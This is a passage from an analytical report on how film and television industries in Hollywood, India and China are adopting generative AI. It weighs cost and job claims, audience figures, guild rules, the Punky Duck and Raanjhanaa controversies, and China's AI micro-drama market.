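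These clauses all bind employers, so they don't stop a film student from learning to use a video generator, or an independent filmmaker outside the guilds' agreements from making a whole feature with one. The directors' contract even has employers pay for a programme to improve members' AI skills. Nearly 500 people attended the guild's yearly technology day in August 2026, where speakers explained hybrid production and companies demonstrated AI tools, according to the DGA's *Digital Day 2026* (2026). Chuang wanted universities to offer their professors something similar.

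### Jorge R. Gutierrez and "Punky Duck"

A quarrel that began at the conference showed that American artists face pressure beyond formal rules. On 27 May, Amazon MGM Studios and Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, launched the GenAI Creators' Fund. It gives filmmakers, online creators and startups money and the use of Project Nara, Amazon's AI production platform. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* names the first three series: *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, *Punky Duck* and *Cupcake & Friends*, which uses Brantz's character. Amazon did not disclose the size of the grants, according to The Decoder.

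Jorge R. Gutierrez, the Mexican animator who made *The Book of Life* and *Maya and the Three*, also made *Punky Duck*. He had mocked AI online for three years and in 2025 called it a "mutant AI cockroach". But he had needed more than a decade to get *The Book of Life* approved, while Amazon approved *Punky Duck* in two months. On stage he compared the experience to having sex "and then they hand you the baby". *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in ‘Punky Duck’* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* story, quotes him as saying he wanted "artists driving tech, and not the other way around".

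The criticism started the same day. Lang writes in *No Punky Duck* that many critics saw the partnership as an endorsement of tools that threaten animators' jobs and exploit their protected work. They were angrier because Gutierrez was known for defending artists. He left the comments on his Instagram post open so people could "get it all out". Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a sellout. Others sent death threats against his family, and he later wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". On 29 May, two days after the announcement, he withdrew from the programme, said he would not make the series and apologised to the people he had upset.

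The panelists could fairly cite this backlash as evidence for their side. An American animator who watched it would conclude that she could lose friends, fans and perhaps her safety by using AI publicly, and a student has less of a reputation to fall back on than Gutierrez had. The backlash is much weaker evidence about audiences, because the people who objected were those who cared enough to write, many of them artists or devoted fans, and the public never got to choose whether to watch *Punky Duck*. TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash* still listed the other two series among the fund's projects.

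### What Hollywood does in private and in public

Artists who have seen what happened to Gutierrez can avoid AI, or they can use it without saying so. Scott Mann, a filmmaker whose company Flawless sells AI tools, said at Cannes that many people were reluctant to admit using it. He wore a pin with an obscene message against AI while he promoted his own products. Mann also said that "everyone is using" assistive AI, meaning tools for jobs such as dubbing and line changes. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and secret use is hard to count. But another company at the festival, NewHollywood.com, was already working with Disney on storyboards, accounting and scheduling, where audiences would never notice AI. None of the films in the festival's programme visibly used AI.

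Hollywood's larger investments in AI are easier to see. Netflix agreed to pay up to $600 million for InterPositive, the AI startup founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, according to TheWrap. Martin Scorsese has started using AI for previsualisation, the rough planning of shots before filming. Darren Aronofsky's studio has released short films about the American Revolution made entirely with AI. In July, AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that the industry was now forming partnerships with AI startups.

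*The Old Stories: Moses* is the most substantial production so far whose maker has given figures. Jon Erwin's company shot it in March 2026, and the first two episodes appeared on Amazon's Prime Video in May. Preparation took three weeks and shooting took one, but Erwin said at Cannes that the first episode took three months rather than six, which presumably includes finishing the pictures after the shoot. TheWrap reported from the festival that the series took half the usual time and budget. These figures come from Erwin, who sells the method, but Ben Kingsley's performance and the 600 jobs make *Moses* very different from a film that two people generate at home. Erwin opposes replacing actors, and he disagreed when Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, called at the conference for an AI protagonist.

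Some powerful people in Hollywood had been trying to draw such lines in private since 2023. Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park*, and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute, organised meetings of filmmakers, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. The first took place that November in the Los Angeles studio of Refik Anadol, an artist who works with AI. Rushfield (2026) published the group's first public statement in *First Look* on 20 August 2026, after a gathering of 120 participants. He had attended the earlier meetings on condition that he keep them off the record.

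The group proposes that Hollywood stop treating all AI as one thing. The term covers both familiar editing tools and generated performances that replace actors, so people who argue about "AI" are often arguing about different uses. The framework sets apart "Human Generative Workflows", in which generative technology stays under detailed human creative control. Connie He's short film, for which artists animated every frame before a model enhanced the images, would surely qualify. A fully AI-generated series such as *Mahabharat* is a harder case, because many artists dispute that writing prompts and picking among the results gives someone detailed control. The group is private and can't impose its categories on studios or guilds, but some of its members are senior enough to make them common practice.

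Visual-effects companies also seem to be moving slowly for practical reasons. At a conference in Turin in October, Shawn Walsh of the effects company Cinesite warned against "dumping one entire process for something else that has an unknown end" (Lang 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). He argued for gradual change that keeps filmmakers in control. Effects companies have delivery dates to meet, so they have reason to distrust untested methods whatever they think of AI.

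Hollywood is averse to only some uses of AI. Many actors and artists oppose generated performers and fully generated work, and they can make life unpleasant for colleagues who disagree. But studios are openly paying for AI-assisted production and, by several accounts, using more of it than they admit. A young American who learned only from public arguments about AI would get a poor idea of what employers want.

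### The dispute over jobs in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, Hannan reports, and production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026.

AI is probably not the main cause of the decline, which is measured from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before any video generator could produce footage fit for a professional series. In 2023 the writers' and actors' strikes shut down the industry for a combined 191 days. When members of the WGA ratified their contract, Michele Mulroney, the president of its western branch, spoke of "industry contraction" (WGA, 2026). The directors and the studios agreed to lobby Washington together for a federal tax credit, which helps when productions are too expensive or are leaving for cheaper places. That would be an odd priority if they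 thought AI had caused most of the losses.

The job figures don't rule out AI as a cause either, because they are totals, which can fall for several reasons at once. AI may already have removed work in particular occupations, and Kay writes that people in the industry understand it to be affecting animation. The figures also stop in February 2026, a month before Erwin shot *Moses*. Finding AI's share would require comparing occupations within Los Angeles. If storyboard artists had lost far more work than drivers and electricians, who depend on the same shoots but whose tasks AI can't do, AI would be a likely cause. Equal losses would suggest that the cause was a drop in the number of productions.

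People who have adopted AI accept that the jobs have gone and say AI can bring them back. According to TheWrap, Erwin responded at the conference to people in Los Angeles who fear for their jobs by asking, "What jobs?" He argues that cheaper production lets studios approve series they would otherwise have turned down. *Moses* is a good example, because biblical epics often film abroad, where landscapes and tax breaks are better, but his crew never left the studio. If Amazon would otherwise have made the series in another country, or not at all, then AI did bring work to Los Angeles.

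But 600 people is a count of heads, and Erwin did not say how long each of them worked. On a series with a one-week shoot, many may have had only a few days' employment. The same savings that make new productions possible also reduce the work in each one:

total work = number of productions × work per production.

If AI halves the work in a typical series, Los Angeles needs twice as many series to keep the same amount of work. Kavanaugh told the conference that AI had cut the budget of the thriller *Bitcoin* from $150 million to $70 million. Some of the $80 million saved would have gone to travel, sets and equipment, and some to wages. Neither he nor Erwin offered evidence that the number of productions will grow fast enough to make up for the lost wages.

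Albie Hecht, a former president of film and television at Nickelodeon, told the conference that people had feared 3D and computer graphics too, and that both had created jobs. "We're hiring," he added, and said that many of the new jobs would be in Los Angeles. Hecht created *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, so Amazon's fund is paying for some of that hiring. He is right that the earlier technologies created jobs, and Chuang's company, PDI, is a good example. But the new jobs did not always go to the people who lost the old ones. Disney closed its hand-drawn animation studio in Florida in 2004, as the studios turned to computer animation.

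Hecht also said that AI can help animators who don't know how to model a digital character or rig it, which means building the controls that move it. This helps animators who have a story but no technical training, but it also reduces their need to hire modellers and riggers.

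## Whether studios abroad use AI more: India

According to TheWrap, Bugaj argued that India was ahead because it already had a full season of fully AI-generated television when Hollywood was presenting its first hybrid series. He is right about the order, since *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh* started seven months before *The Old Stories: Moses*. But American and British studios produced the first full-length AI-animated feature film, in 2024, according to *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*, an April 2026 Reuters investigation in The Business Standard.

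Bugaj's phrase "full season" is harder to check. JioStar (2025) promised 100 episodes in the first instalment when it announced the series. Only two were out by 3 November, nine days after the launch, according to 123telugu's *OTT* (2025), a report on viewers' reactions. At two a week, about 60 would have appeared by the time Bugaj spoke. JioStar may have sped up, or Bugaj may have meant a season shorter than 100 episodes. Either way, India had far more hours of fully AI-generated television than Hollywood did, but one series isn't enough evidence that Indian studios in general use AI more.

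### How Collective made "Mahabharat"

The Mahabharata is an ancient Hindu epic about a war between two branches of a royal family, the Pandavas and the Kauravas. JioStar, a joint venture of Reliance Industries and Disney, began streaming the new version on JioHotstar on 25 October 2025 and broadcasting it on its television channel Star Plus the next day. The producer, Collective Media Network, belongs to Collective Artists Network, a leading Bollywood talent agency that bought the AI company Galleri5 in 2024.

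Collective also made an AI *Mahabharat* for the public broadcaster, Doordarshan, and the streaming service Waves. Deccan Herald reported that it premiered on the same day as JioStar's series, so the two are easy to confuse. JioStar's audience figures cover only its own series.

A text prompt gives a filmmaker little control over how a character moves or what his face does. Collective therefore starts with human performers, in a process that Reuters saw in Bengaluru:

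1. Actors perform in suits fitted with sensors, which record the movements of their bodies as 3D data.
2. Smartphones record their facial expressions.
3. Collective feeds both recordings into its AI system, which generates characters that move and react as the actors did.

The characters also have to look the same from one shot to the next, which is difficult because a generator makes each shot separately and can change a prince's nose or the colour of his armour. *Galleri5 launches India’s first AI cinema OS at India AI Summit* (2026) lists a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as part of the company's production system, along with tools for matching lips to speech and sharpening the picture. LoRA keeps a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, fixed and trains a small correction to them, for instance on pictures of one character. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million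 numbers, but a correction made by multiplying two narrow tables, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, needs only 128,000. A studio can therefore make a separate correction for each character, even in an epic with a very large cast.

Vijay Subramaniam, Collective's chief executive, said that 130 or 140 people worked on the series, including writers, directors and sketch artists. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay Subramaniam on AI 'Mahabharat'*, he compared the work to making an animated film and called it "hardcore engineering, not just prompting". Reuters doesn't report how much of *Mahabharat* came from motion capture. If much of it did, the series is more like *Moses* than the labels "fully AI-generated" and "hybrid" suggest. Actors perform in both, though Ben Kingsley's own face appears in *Moses* while the faces in *Mahabharat* are generated.

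### What AI saves

Subramaniam estimated that making the series conventionally, with the same visuals, would have cost ₹150–200 crore (a crore is 10 million), or very roughly $17–23 million. Three Indian executives have said how much AI saves, and their claims imply very different budgets for a production that would conventionally cost ₹150 crore.

| Who made the claim | Claim | What a ₹150 crore production would cost |
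|---|---|---|
| Subramaniam, Collective, 2025 | The cost "on the ground" falls to nearly one hundredth | ₹1.5 crore |
| Vikram Malhotra, Abundantia Entertainment, November 2025 | AI could save 50–90 per cent | ₹15–75 crore |
| Rahul Regulapati, Galleri5, April 2026 | The cost of mythology and fantasy falls to one-fifth | ₹30 crore |

One hundredth can't be the whole cost, because ₹1.5 crore shared among 130 people is about ₹115,000 ($1,300) each for the entire production, with nothing left for computing. Subramaniam presumably meant only the part of the budget that pays for sets, cameras and shooting. Regulapati's one-fifth is more believable, but he runs the studio that sells the method. Outsiders can't check these claims, because producers say their contracts with technology partners prevent them from disclosing costs, according to exchange4media's *High Costs, Long Timelines* (2025).

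The consulting firm EY expects much less for the industry as a whole. It estimates that AI could cut Indian media and entertainment companies' costs by 15 per cent over the medium term and raise their revenue by 10 per cent. Both sets of figures could be right, because most of what these companies make is not mythological spectacle, and programmes such as talk shows don't need AI to generate battle scenes.

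By November 2026 Subramaniam was playing down the savings, though a year earlier he had given cheaper production as a reason for buying Galleri5. Patrika's *‘दर्शक AI नहीं, कहानी और किरदार देखने आते हैं’* (2026), whose title means roughly "viewers come for the story and characters, not AI", reports his view that AI doesn't automatically make a production cheaper. He said a good show still needs excellent writers, directors and artists, as well as heavy spending on technology. He now thought the main benefit was that creators could attempt worlds that had been too grand to be commercially practical. He was promoting a second season when he said this, so he had reason to talk about quality.

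The claims about time agree more closely. Regulapati told Reuters that production takes a quarter of the time it used to. Outlook Business reports that JioHotstar's series took between a fifth and a third of the usual time, because teams developed ideas, generated pictures and finished episodes in parallel. Malhotra planned to complete each of two mythological features in 10 to 12 months, instead of the two to three years such films typically take. All three estimates come from companies with AI productions to promote.

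### Views, viewers and ratings

JioHotstar counted 6.5 million video views of *Mahabharat* on its first day. *AI meets mythology* (Moniz, 2025) reported that the total had reached 26.5 million about two weeks after the launch. In April 2026, JioStar told Reuters that the series had received at least 26.5 million views. JioStar probably gave Reuters an old number, though the repeated figure could also mean that hardly anyone watched after mid-November. In June, *JioStar doubles down on AI entertainment*, an article on the trade site Indian Television, still cited the first-day figure as evidence of success.

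JioHotstar gave its figures without defining a view or saying what share of people finished an episode. Someone who starts ten episodes can account for ten views, and someone who gives up after a minute may count as much as someone who watches to the end. Even if each of the 26.5 million views had come from a different person, fewer than 9 per cent of the service's 300 million users would have tried the series. The total is also not comparable with the 200 million people who, according to Reuters, watched an earlier television version between 1988 and 1990, because that figure counts viewers rather than views. The new total also leaves out anyone who watched on Star Plus.

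The series still had a good first day. JioHotstar said it reached more than twice as many people as the platform's programmes usually do. But first-day viewing mostly reflects curiosity, and few Indians had seen a fully AI-generated series before. Over the next two weeks or so, the series drew another 20 million views, or about 1.3 million a day. That was a fifth of the first day's total, even though there were more episodes to watch.

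Ratings show only whether the people who chose to rate something liked it. When Reuters looked, *Mahabharat* had 1.4 out of 10 on IMDb, where the lowest possible score is 1. If every rater had given either 1 or 10, about 96% would have given 1. A score that low suggests that many raters were protesting, though the series may also have been very bad. The score doesn't show what a typical viewer thought, and neither does IWMBuzz's *Mahabharat Ek Dharmayudh Review* (2025), which praised the series' costumes and grandeur when it launched and called it "a visual feast".

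Bugaj acknowledged to TheWrap that the series hadn't connected with audiences as JioStar would have wanted, but said that AI was not the reason. "Indian consumers kind of don't care," he said. He thought they would like a good show and dislike a bad one regardless of how it was made. He added that now that JioStar had been first, it was time to make excellent things.

The complaints partly support him. Some reviewers on IMDb criticised poor lip-sync and unnatural styling, and one viewer on social media objected to a bedside desk that looked too modern for the period. These complaints are about quality, and viewers might make them about any cheap historical drama, but AI probably caused some of the faults. The desk may be another case of a generator defaulting to what was common in its training material, since most bedside furniture there is modern. JioStar loses viewers who dislike such mistakes,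 even if they have no objection to AI itself.

Some Indians do object to AI itself. In October 2026 people accused the makers of three big films, *Ramayana*, *Jailer 2* and *Dada*, of using it in their promotional material. In Hindustan Times' *National Award-winning VFX expert Arun Kumar says criticism around Ramayana, Jailer 2* (2026), Kumar attributes the criticism to growing confusion between AI and ordinary computer graphics. He may be right, but people indifferent to AI would have had no reason to make the accusation. The suspicion doesn't seem to have hurt *Ramayana* much, since its first part earned ₹221 crore worldwide in two days in November, according to Just Bollywood's *Mahabharat* (2026). Bugaj's remark may therefore be truer of people who buy tickets than of people who post about films, although national surveys are a better guide to what the public thinks.

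### Why Indian studios moved faster

Financial pressure is one reason Indian studios have turned to fully AI-generated productions. Indian cinemas sold 1.03 billion tickets in 2019 and 832 million in 2025, a fall of 19 per cent, according to figures from the consulting firm Ormax Media cited by Reuters. Box-office revenue still reached a record $1.4 billion in 2025, but it depended on a few hits and higher ticket prices. Revenue was only about $1.70 per admission, so an Indian producer needs a very large audience to pay for an expensive film. However, Los Angeles has also been losing work, so financial pressure alone can't explain why Hollywood studios mostly haven't made the same change.

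India's taste for mythology explains more of its studios' use of AI. Mythological stories have millions of devout followers, and a producer doesn't have to buy the rights to an ancient epic or explain its plot. But they call for palaces, armies and gods, which are expensive to build or animate. Cost pushed the book adaptation *Maharaja in Denims* towards AI. Its makers dropped a live-action version because historical settings were too expensive, then started again without sets, actors or cameras.

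India also has 22 official languages, so a film can't become a national hit without dubbing. Audiences have long complained that actors' mouths don't match the dubbed words. NeuralGarage, a startup in Bengaluru, alters the speaker's lips and jaw in finished footage to match a soundtrack in another language. Its co-founder showed Reuters a generated character speaking English and, within minutes, had him speaking German. Yash Raj Films, one of India's largest studios, used the technology to dub its Hindi film *War 2* into Telugu, a language of southern India.

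AI-assisted dubbing could easily spread further than AI-generated epics, because nearly every film aimed at a national audience needs dubbing and few are mythological epics. It also threatens voice artists. The Hollywood Reporter India has reported that AI is replacing them in the country and that no law prevents this.

Indian studios also face weaker contractual limits than Hollywood studios, whose guild agreements require an actor's consent for many digital alterations, according to Reuters. JioStar's leaders want to keep this freedom. In a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Uday Shankar*, the company's vice-chairman called for rules that speed up growth and warned against copying Western regulation wholesale. He described Hollywood's approach to AI as defensive. An employer would naturally see it that way, since Hollywood's guilds are defending their members' right to refuse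 or be paid.

Technology companies have encouraged the studios. Microsoft supplies Collective with computing power, and Google worked with the director Shakun Batra on a five-part series made with its video generator, Veo 3. Both companies gain when a film industry depends on their products.

Still, the change was much narrower than Bugaj's talk of a whole industry suggests, and India's use of AI seems a good deal like Hollywood's. In November 2025, a month after *Mahabharat* began, exchange4media found that India's top production houses had not started making AI-generated films, though many were using AI tools for complicated sequences. Only a handful of producers in Mumbai had gone further.

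Abundantia is the clearest case of an established producer betting on AI. It has announced an investment in an $11 million AI studio, and its founder, Malhotra, told Reuters that he expects content "generated or assisted" by AI to bring in a third of its revenue within three years. The word "assisted" makes this forecast easy to meet, because a film with AI-generated crowds in two scenes could count towards it.

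### The new ending of "Raanjhanaa"

In August 2025, Eros Media World re-released the 2013 Hindi romance *Raanjhanaa* with an ending altered by AI. The hero dies in the original, but in the new version he opens his eyes and the woman he loves smiles through her tears. Dhanush, who plays him, wrote that the change had "stripped the film of its very soul" and set a worrying precedent for art and artists. The director, Aanand L. Rai, also objected, telling The Hollywood Reporter India that "your machines can't create films".

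Dhanush's objection concerns consent as well as taste. An actor chooses a role partly for how the story ends, and he plays the earlier scenes to prepare for that ending. If a company can change the ending 12 years later, he no longer knows what he is agreeing to be in. A less famous Indian actor would have the same complaint but would be much less likely to be heard.

Eros could answer that people bought tickets. PVR Inox, India's largest cinema chain, told Reuters that it sold 35 per cent of the available tickets for the Tamil-language version in August, 12 percentage points more than the average in 2025. This is better evidence than a view count because the audience paid, but a chain can fill a larger share of its seats by scheduling fewer showings. Some people may also have gone out of curiosity about the row or because they like Dhanush, a major Tamil star. To find out whether the new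 ending sold tickets, Eros would have had to show the original ending in similar cinemas at the same time.

The company took the result as encouragement anyway. Pradeep Dwivedi, its chief executive, said Eros was reviewing its catalogue of 3,000 titles for others it could adapt with AI. He called the plan "both a revenue opportunity and a creative renewal strategy". Revenue was a concern because sales at Eros's Indian unit had recently fallen 44 per cent in a year.

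Anurag Kashyap, a Bollywood director, objects to fully AI-generated films. When Collective announced *Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal*, an AI-generated feature about the monkey god, he wrote that it threatened the interests of artists in the Hindi film industry. His criticism is stronger because Collective is also a talent agency. Actors pay an agency to find them work and bargain for them, and they might reasonably wonder how hard it will bargain if it also owns a studio that can make films without them.

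Subramaniam dismissed such critics as "armchair activists" and said he would make his clients more money than ever. He imagines an actor licensing a digital likeness to "work 700 days a year". That could suit a star, but it offers little to an extra or a sound recordist, whose likeness nobody wants to license. Subramaniam also said that Indian composers once hired orchestras of 80 or 90 players and now use software, and asked why nobody had complained about the lost jobs. But this example supports Kashyap, because the composers kept working while the players lost their jobs.

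Kashyap told Reuters that he worried about the lack of guardrails, but he accepted that studios would use AI for mythological films because cinema in India is "purely business". On this account, Indian filmmakers have less power than American ones to refuse AI, but are not necessarily keener on it.

### AI productions after "Mahabharat"

Indian companies have announced many more AI productions since then. In April 2026 Collective was planning eight AI-generated titles about Hindu deities. In June JioStar was developing the television series *Makaraj*, the feature *Hanuman* and several short dramas, according to Business Today's *JioStar's next content play* (2026). In July the streaming service Zee5 and Collective announced six more titles drawn from Indian history and mythology, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Collective Studios partners with Zee 5 to unveil six AI-driven Historyverse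 originals* (2026).

Finished work has come more slowly. Malhotra, whose company is Collective's partner on *Chiranjeevi Hanuman*, wanted to release it by the middle of 2026, but no report of a release has turned up. His other mythological feature, *Jai Santoshi Mata*, which is half live action, was due by the end of the year. The director Vivek Anchalia finished *Naisha*, which exchange4media calls India's first full-length AI-generated feature, in May 2025. He then postponed its cinema release to rework it with better tools. Other producers will also be tempted to delay while the tools keep improving this fast, because a film that takes a year to make can look dated by the time it comes out. Dominic Lees, who studies AI and film at the University of Reading, told Reuters that AI filmmaking would shift to India "if they can deliver".

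JioHotstar scheduled a second season of *Mahabharat* for 24 November 2026. It has 25 episodes, compared with the 100 JioStar had promised for the first instalment. The new director, Rohit Jaising Vaid, has won a National Award, India's main state prize for film. A shorter season under an experienced director fits Bugaj's promise to concentrate on quality.

Directors of ordinary star vehicles are using AI too. In December Karthik Dandu, who directed the Telugu film *Vrushakarma*, starring Naga Chaitanya, acknowledged that he had used AI in it. He called it cost-effective and said the future belonged to it, according to Hindustan Times' *Vrushakarma director Karthik Dandu admits using AI in Naga Chaitanya-starrer* (2026). The word "admits" in the headline suggests that AI still carries some stigma in India too.

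These projects are creating some of the jobs that the panelists feared young Americans would miss. JioStar set out in 2026 to hire about 80 AI specialists and engineers, some for new posts such as "Visionscaper" and "Soundscaper". To lead the work, though, it chose Bugaj, an American. JioStar (2026) announced his appointment that February, emphasising his Emmy and his work at Genvid. At least for its most senior AI post, the company looked for long experience in entertainment.

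## Whether studios abroad use AI more: China

Bugaj said at the conference that China already had a $20 billion domestic industry in generative AI anime, according to TheWrap. The closest category in published statistics is the AI comic drama, also called AI manhua drama or manju, a type of micro-drama with AI-generated pictures in the style of a comic or anime. Micro-dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes of one to three minutes.

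No published estimate of the value of AI comic dramas comes near $20 billion. The research firm DataEye valued them at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry* (2026). iiMedia Research's white paper *2025-2026年中国AI漫剧行业趋势白皮书* puts animated micro-dramas at just under 19 billion yuan for the same year. 点点数据 (Diandian Data, 2026) expected comic dramas to grow by 46.6 per cent in 2026, to about 24.6 billion yuan. In July DataEye forecast 40 billion, according to DoNews' *WAIC论坛首发数据* (2026). DataEye's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (2026) values micro-dramas of all kinds at 100 billion yuan in 2025 and at least 120 billion in 2026.

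The table converts these figures at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| What the estimate covers | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Bugaj's $20 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comic dramas, 2025 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Animated micro-dramas, 2025 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Comic dramas, 2026 (forecast) | 24.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| AI and comic dramas, 2026 (July forecast) | 40 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| All micro-dramas, 2025 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
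| All micro-dramas, 2026 (forecast) | 120 | 17.9 | 1.1 |

Somebody may have mistaken yuan for dollars. In January 2026 the brokerage 金元证券 (Jinyuan Securities, 2026) valued the comic-drama market at 20 billion yuan, the same number Bugaj gave in dollars. Bugaj may instead have meant the market for all micro-dramas, which is worth $15–18 billion. Cheng paraphrases the figure instead of quoting it, so the mistake could also be his. No evidence favours any of these explanations.

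Even 16.8 billion yuan may be too high for AI work alone. Diandian gives the same figure for all comic dramas, a category that includes simple animations of existing comics. When DataEye measures free micro-dramas, it counts the platforms' own investment as well as advertising revenue, so its "market size" can exceed what viewers and advertisers pay.

The term "anime" was also becoming inaccurate. In the first half of 2026, "simulated human" serials, which use generated faces to imitate live action, drew 67 per cent of the views DataEye counted for AI and comic dramas.

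### From web novel to phone

A typical AI comic drama starts as a web novel. According to CRI Online's *100,000 Titles, a Production Frenzy* (2026), a studio can put a 400,000-word novel through a script generator, and an editor can turn the result into 12 episodes within a day. The lead artist then sketches each character once, and AI produces the other poses, which used to take nearly two months to draw by hand. A video generator animates the scenes, and other tools supply the voices.

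The leading generator for this work is Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026 by ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. Xinhua reports that it can make a sequence of several shots in about a minute from fairly simple prompts. DataEye estimates that Seedance takes 69 per cent of the revenue that video models earn from AI dramas, and Kling, from the video company Kuaishou, 17 per cent. DataEye attributes Seedance's lead to its consistent characters and reliable output in bulk. Collective used LoRA to keep characters consistent in India, but Li Yuan, founder of the studio Qixiang Culture, said in January that the studio used to train a separate model for this and now needed only three to nine pictures.

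Both large studios and people working alone make these serials. In DataEye's figures for the first half of 2026, Yingmi Technology's 91 titles drew 3.9 billion views, while Xi'an Lingxi Pictures drew nearly 1.6 billion with only two. The panelists had in mind competitors like Zhang Haohua, born in 2002, who told Xinhua that he could not put together a film crew as a new graduate, but that AI micro-dramas gave him the chance to direct.

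Estimates of the cost differ widely. Producers told CRI Online that a premium comic drama of 35 seven-minute episodes used to take nearly nine months and cost more than 1 million yuan. With AI, it took four months and cost less than 500,000 yuan ($75,000), or about 2,000 yuan a minute. By October, some large companies in Hangzhou were generating 100-minute dramas for under 20,000 yuan ($3,000), or 200 yuan a minute, according to *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026). The tools had improved by then, but the cheaper dramas are probably also less ambitious.

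### Advertising, subsidies and censorship

Some platforms charge viewers to unlock episodes, and others show them free with advertisements. DataEye estimates that the free model brought in about two-thirds of live-action micro-drama revenue in 2025. A free platform such as ByteDance's Hongguo pays for marketing and gives the producer a guaranteed fee plus a share of the advertising revenue. Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a China chapter by the Beijing law firm Haiwen & Partners, explains that the producer's return depends on how long people watch and how many finish. Producers therefore have good reason to copy what kept viewers watching earlier dramas.

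A producer quoted in Xiao's *AI animated micro-dramas fuel new race among China's video platforms* put the net profit from 10 million views at about 100,000 yuan for a free title and 200,000–300,000 yuan for a paid one. Most titles never reach that many views. The average AI or comic drama on Douyin drew 4.1 million views in June 2026, and a few hits raised that average. Of the 221,900 titles added there in the first half of the year, 1,055, or about one in 210, passed 100 million views.

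Producers also buy advertisements to attract viewers. This spending jumped early in 2026, then fell to about 130 million yuan a day in late April and May. DataEye attributed the fall to more expensive AI computing, stricter content review and less generous terms from the platforms.

Local governments support the format too. Linping, a district in Zhejiang province, set aside more than 100 million yuan for micro-drama creators, with up to 2 million yuan for a single drama, according to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* (2026). The maximum is four times the cost of the premium comic drama in CRI Online's example, though few AI titles are likely to receive it. Much of this money also goes to micro-dramas in general, including those with human actors. But Shenzhen's March 2026 scheme specifically supports AI dramas and exports, the newspaper Southern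 Metropolis Daily reported in August.

The state also decides what producers may show. Under the rules The Next Web describes, provincial officials must approve a production that costs more than 1 million yuan, while platforms vet the cheapest ones. AI cuts budgets, which moves serials into a tier with lighter review. The broadcasting regulator issued new measures in August that may have changed this. It also requires platforms to label AI dramas.

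In January the regulator began a campaign against AI videos that distort classics or harm minors. Platforms removed *Failed the Gaokao, Tricked Classmates into Enrolling in an Underworld University* (the gaokao is the university entrance exam) after it had drawn 140 million views. By September 2026, authorities had taken down 68,000 micro-dramas that year, more than 90 per cent of them AI-made, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026). More than 90 per cent of new releases were also AI-made, so AI titles may not break the rules more often than others.

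A Chinese director could use AI to make a film like the Malaysian one Bugaj praised, but couldn't show it on the platforms where the audience is.

### How much of China's output is AI-made

AI-generated titles took 38 per cent of the places in DataEye's top 100 comic dramas in January 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The Next Web, which reports this widely repeated figure, describes the list as a top 100 of micro-dramas. But gmt8press' *AI reshapes the production mode of short drama* (2026) identifies it as a list of comic dramas, which leaves out ordinary live-action serials. The increase is very large, but it took place within one genre. Among short dramas of all kinds, AI-generated ones drew nearly 30 per cent of views over the Spring Festival holiday in February.

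AI's share of new titles then rose much higher. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* that, according to a September announcement by the regulator, China released 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, more than 90 per cent of them AI-generated. The regulator said this was 13 times the total for all of 2025, which would put that total at only about 33,000. Yet DataEye counted more than 162,000 new micro-dramas with paid promotion that year. The regulator and DataEye must be counting different things, so the thirteenfold growth is doubtful. The AI share is easier to believe, because Ang gives a similar figure, over 95 per cent, for the first quarter.

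AI's share of the money is far smaller than its share of new titles. If DataEye's forecasts are right, AI and comic dramas will bring in 40 billion of 120 billion yuan in 2026, or a third. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University study by 张 (Zhang), 蒋 (Jiang) and colleagues (2026), forecasts 200 billion yuan for all micro-dramas, which would reduce the AI share to a fifth. Both forecasts for the whole market are months older than the one for AI, so the fractions are rough. Live-action serials, now fewer than one in ten new titles, probably still bring in most of the money.

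Crews and actors have still lost work. Ang reports that film studios in Hengdian, China's best-known production centre, are now empty as the industry turns to AI. Long series may be doing better. Producers registered 801 television and online dramas in the first eight months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, though not all will be filmed. The regulator has promised financial support for live-action micro-dramas, which it considers the main source of good work.

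Nobody has yet counted the jobs gained and lost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, before most of the change. DataEye says more than 500,000 people now work on or create AI and comic dramas, but it bases that estimate partly on visits to AI tools' websites, and many of those visitors would be hobbyists.

### Chinese actors and their likenesses

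China has no independent equivalent of SAG-AFTRA to negotiate over AI, and the legal system does not support strikes by actors. The Chambers guide says that unauthorised use of performers' faces, voices and performances in AI videos has become an acute problem over the past year. An actor who objects can rely on the Beijing Internet Court's standard of "recognisability", which protects her if people can recognise her in the generated figure. The actors' committee of a national broadcasting association has also issued statements that agents can cite in negotiations.

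Some companies now pay performers for their likenesses. In April 2026 iQiyi, a streaming service once similar to Netflix, announced that it was turning its app into a social platform for AI-generated videos. The same month it said that more than 100 artists had licensed their likenesses, voices and performance data to it. Each licence covers only a particular project and role. A talent agency, Yuxiao Media, recruits performers for "digital doubles" and offers them a base fee plus a share of revenue. The Chambers lawyers compare this to the payments SAG-AFTRA won in 2023.

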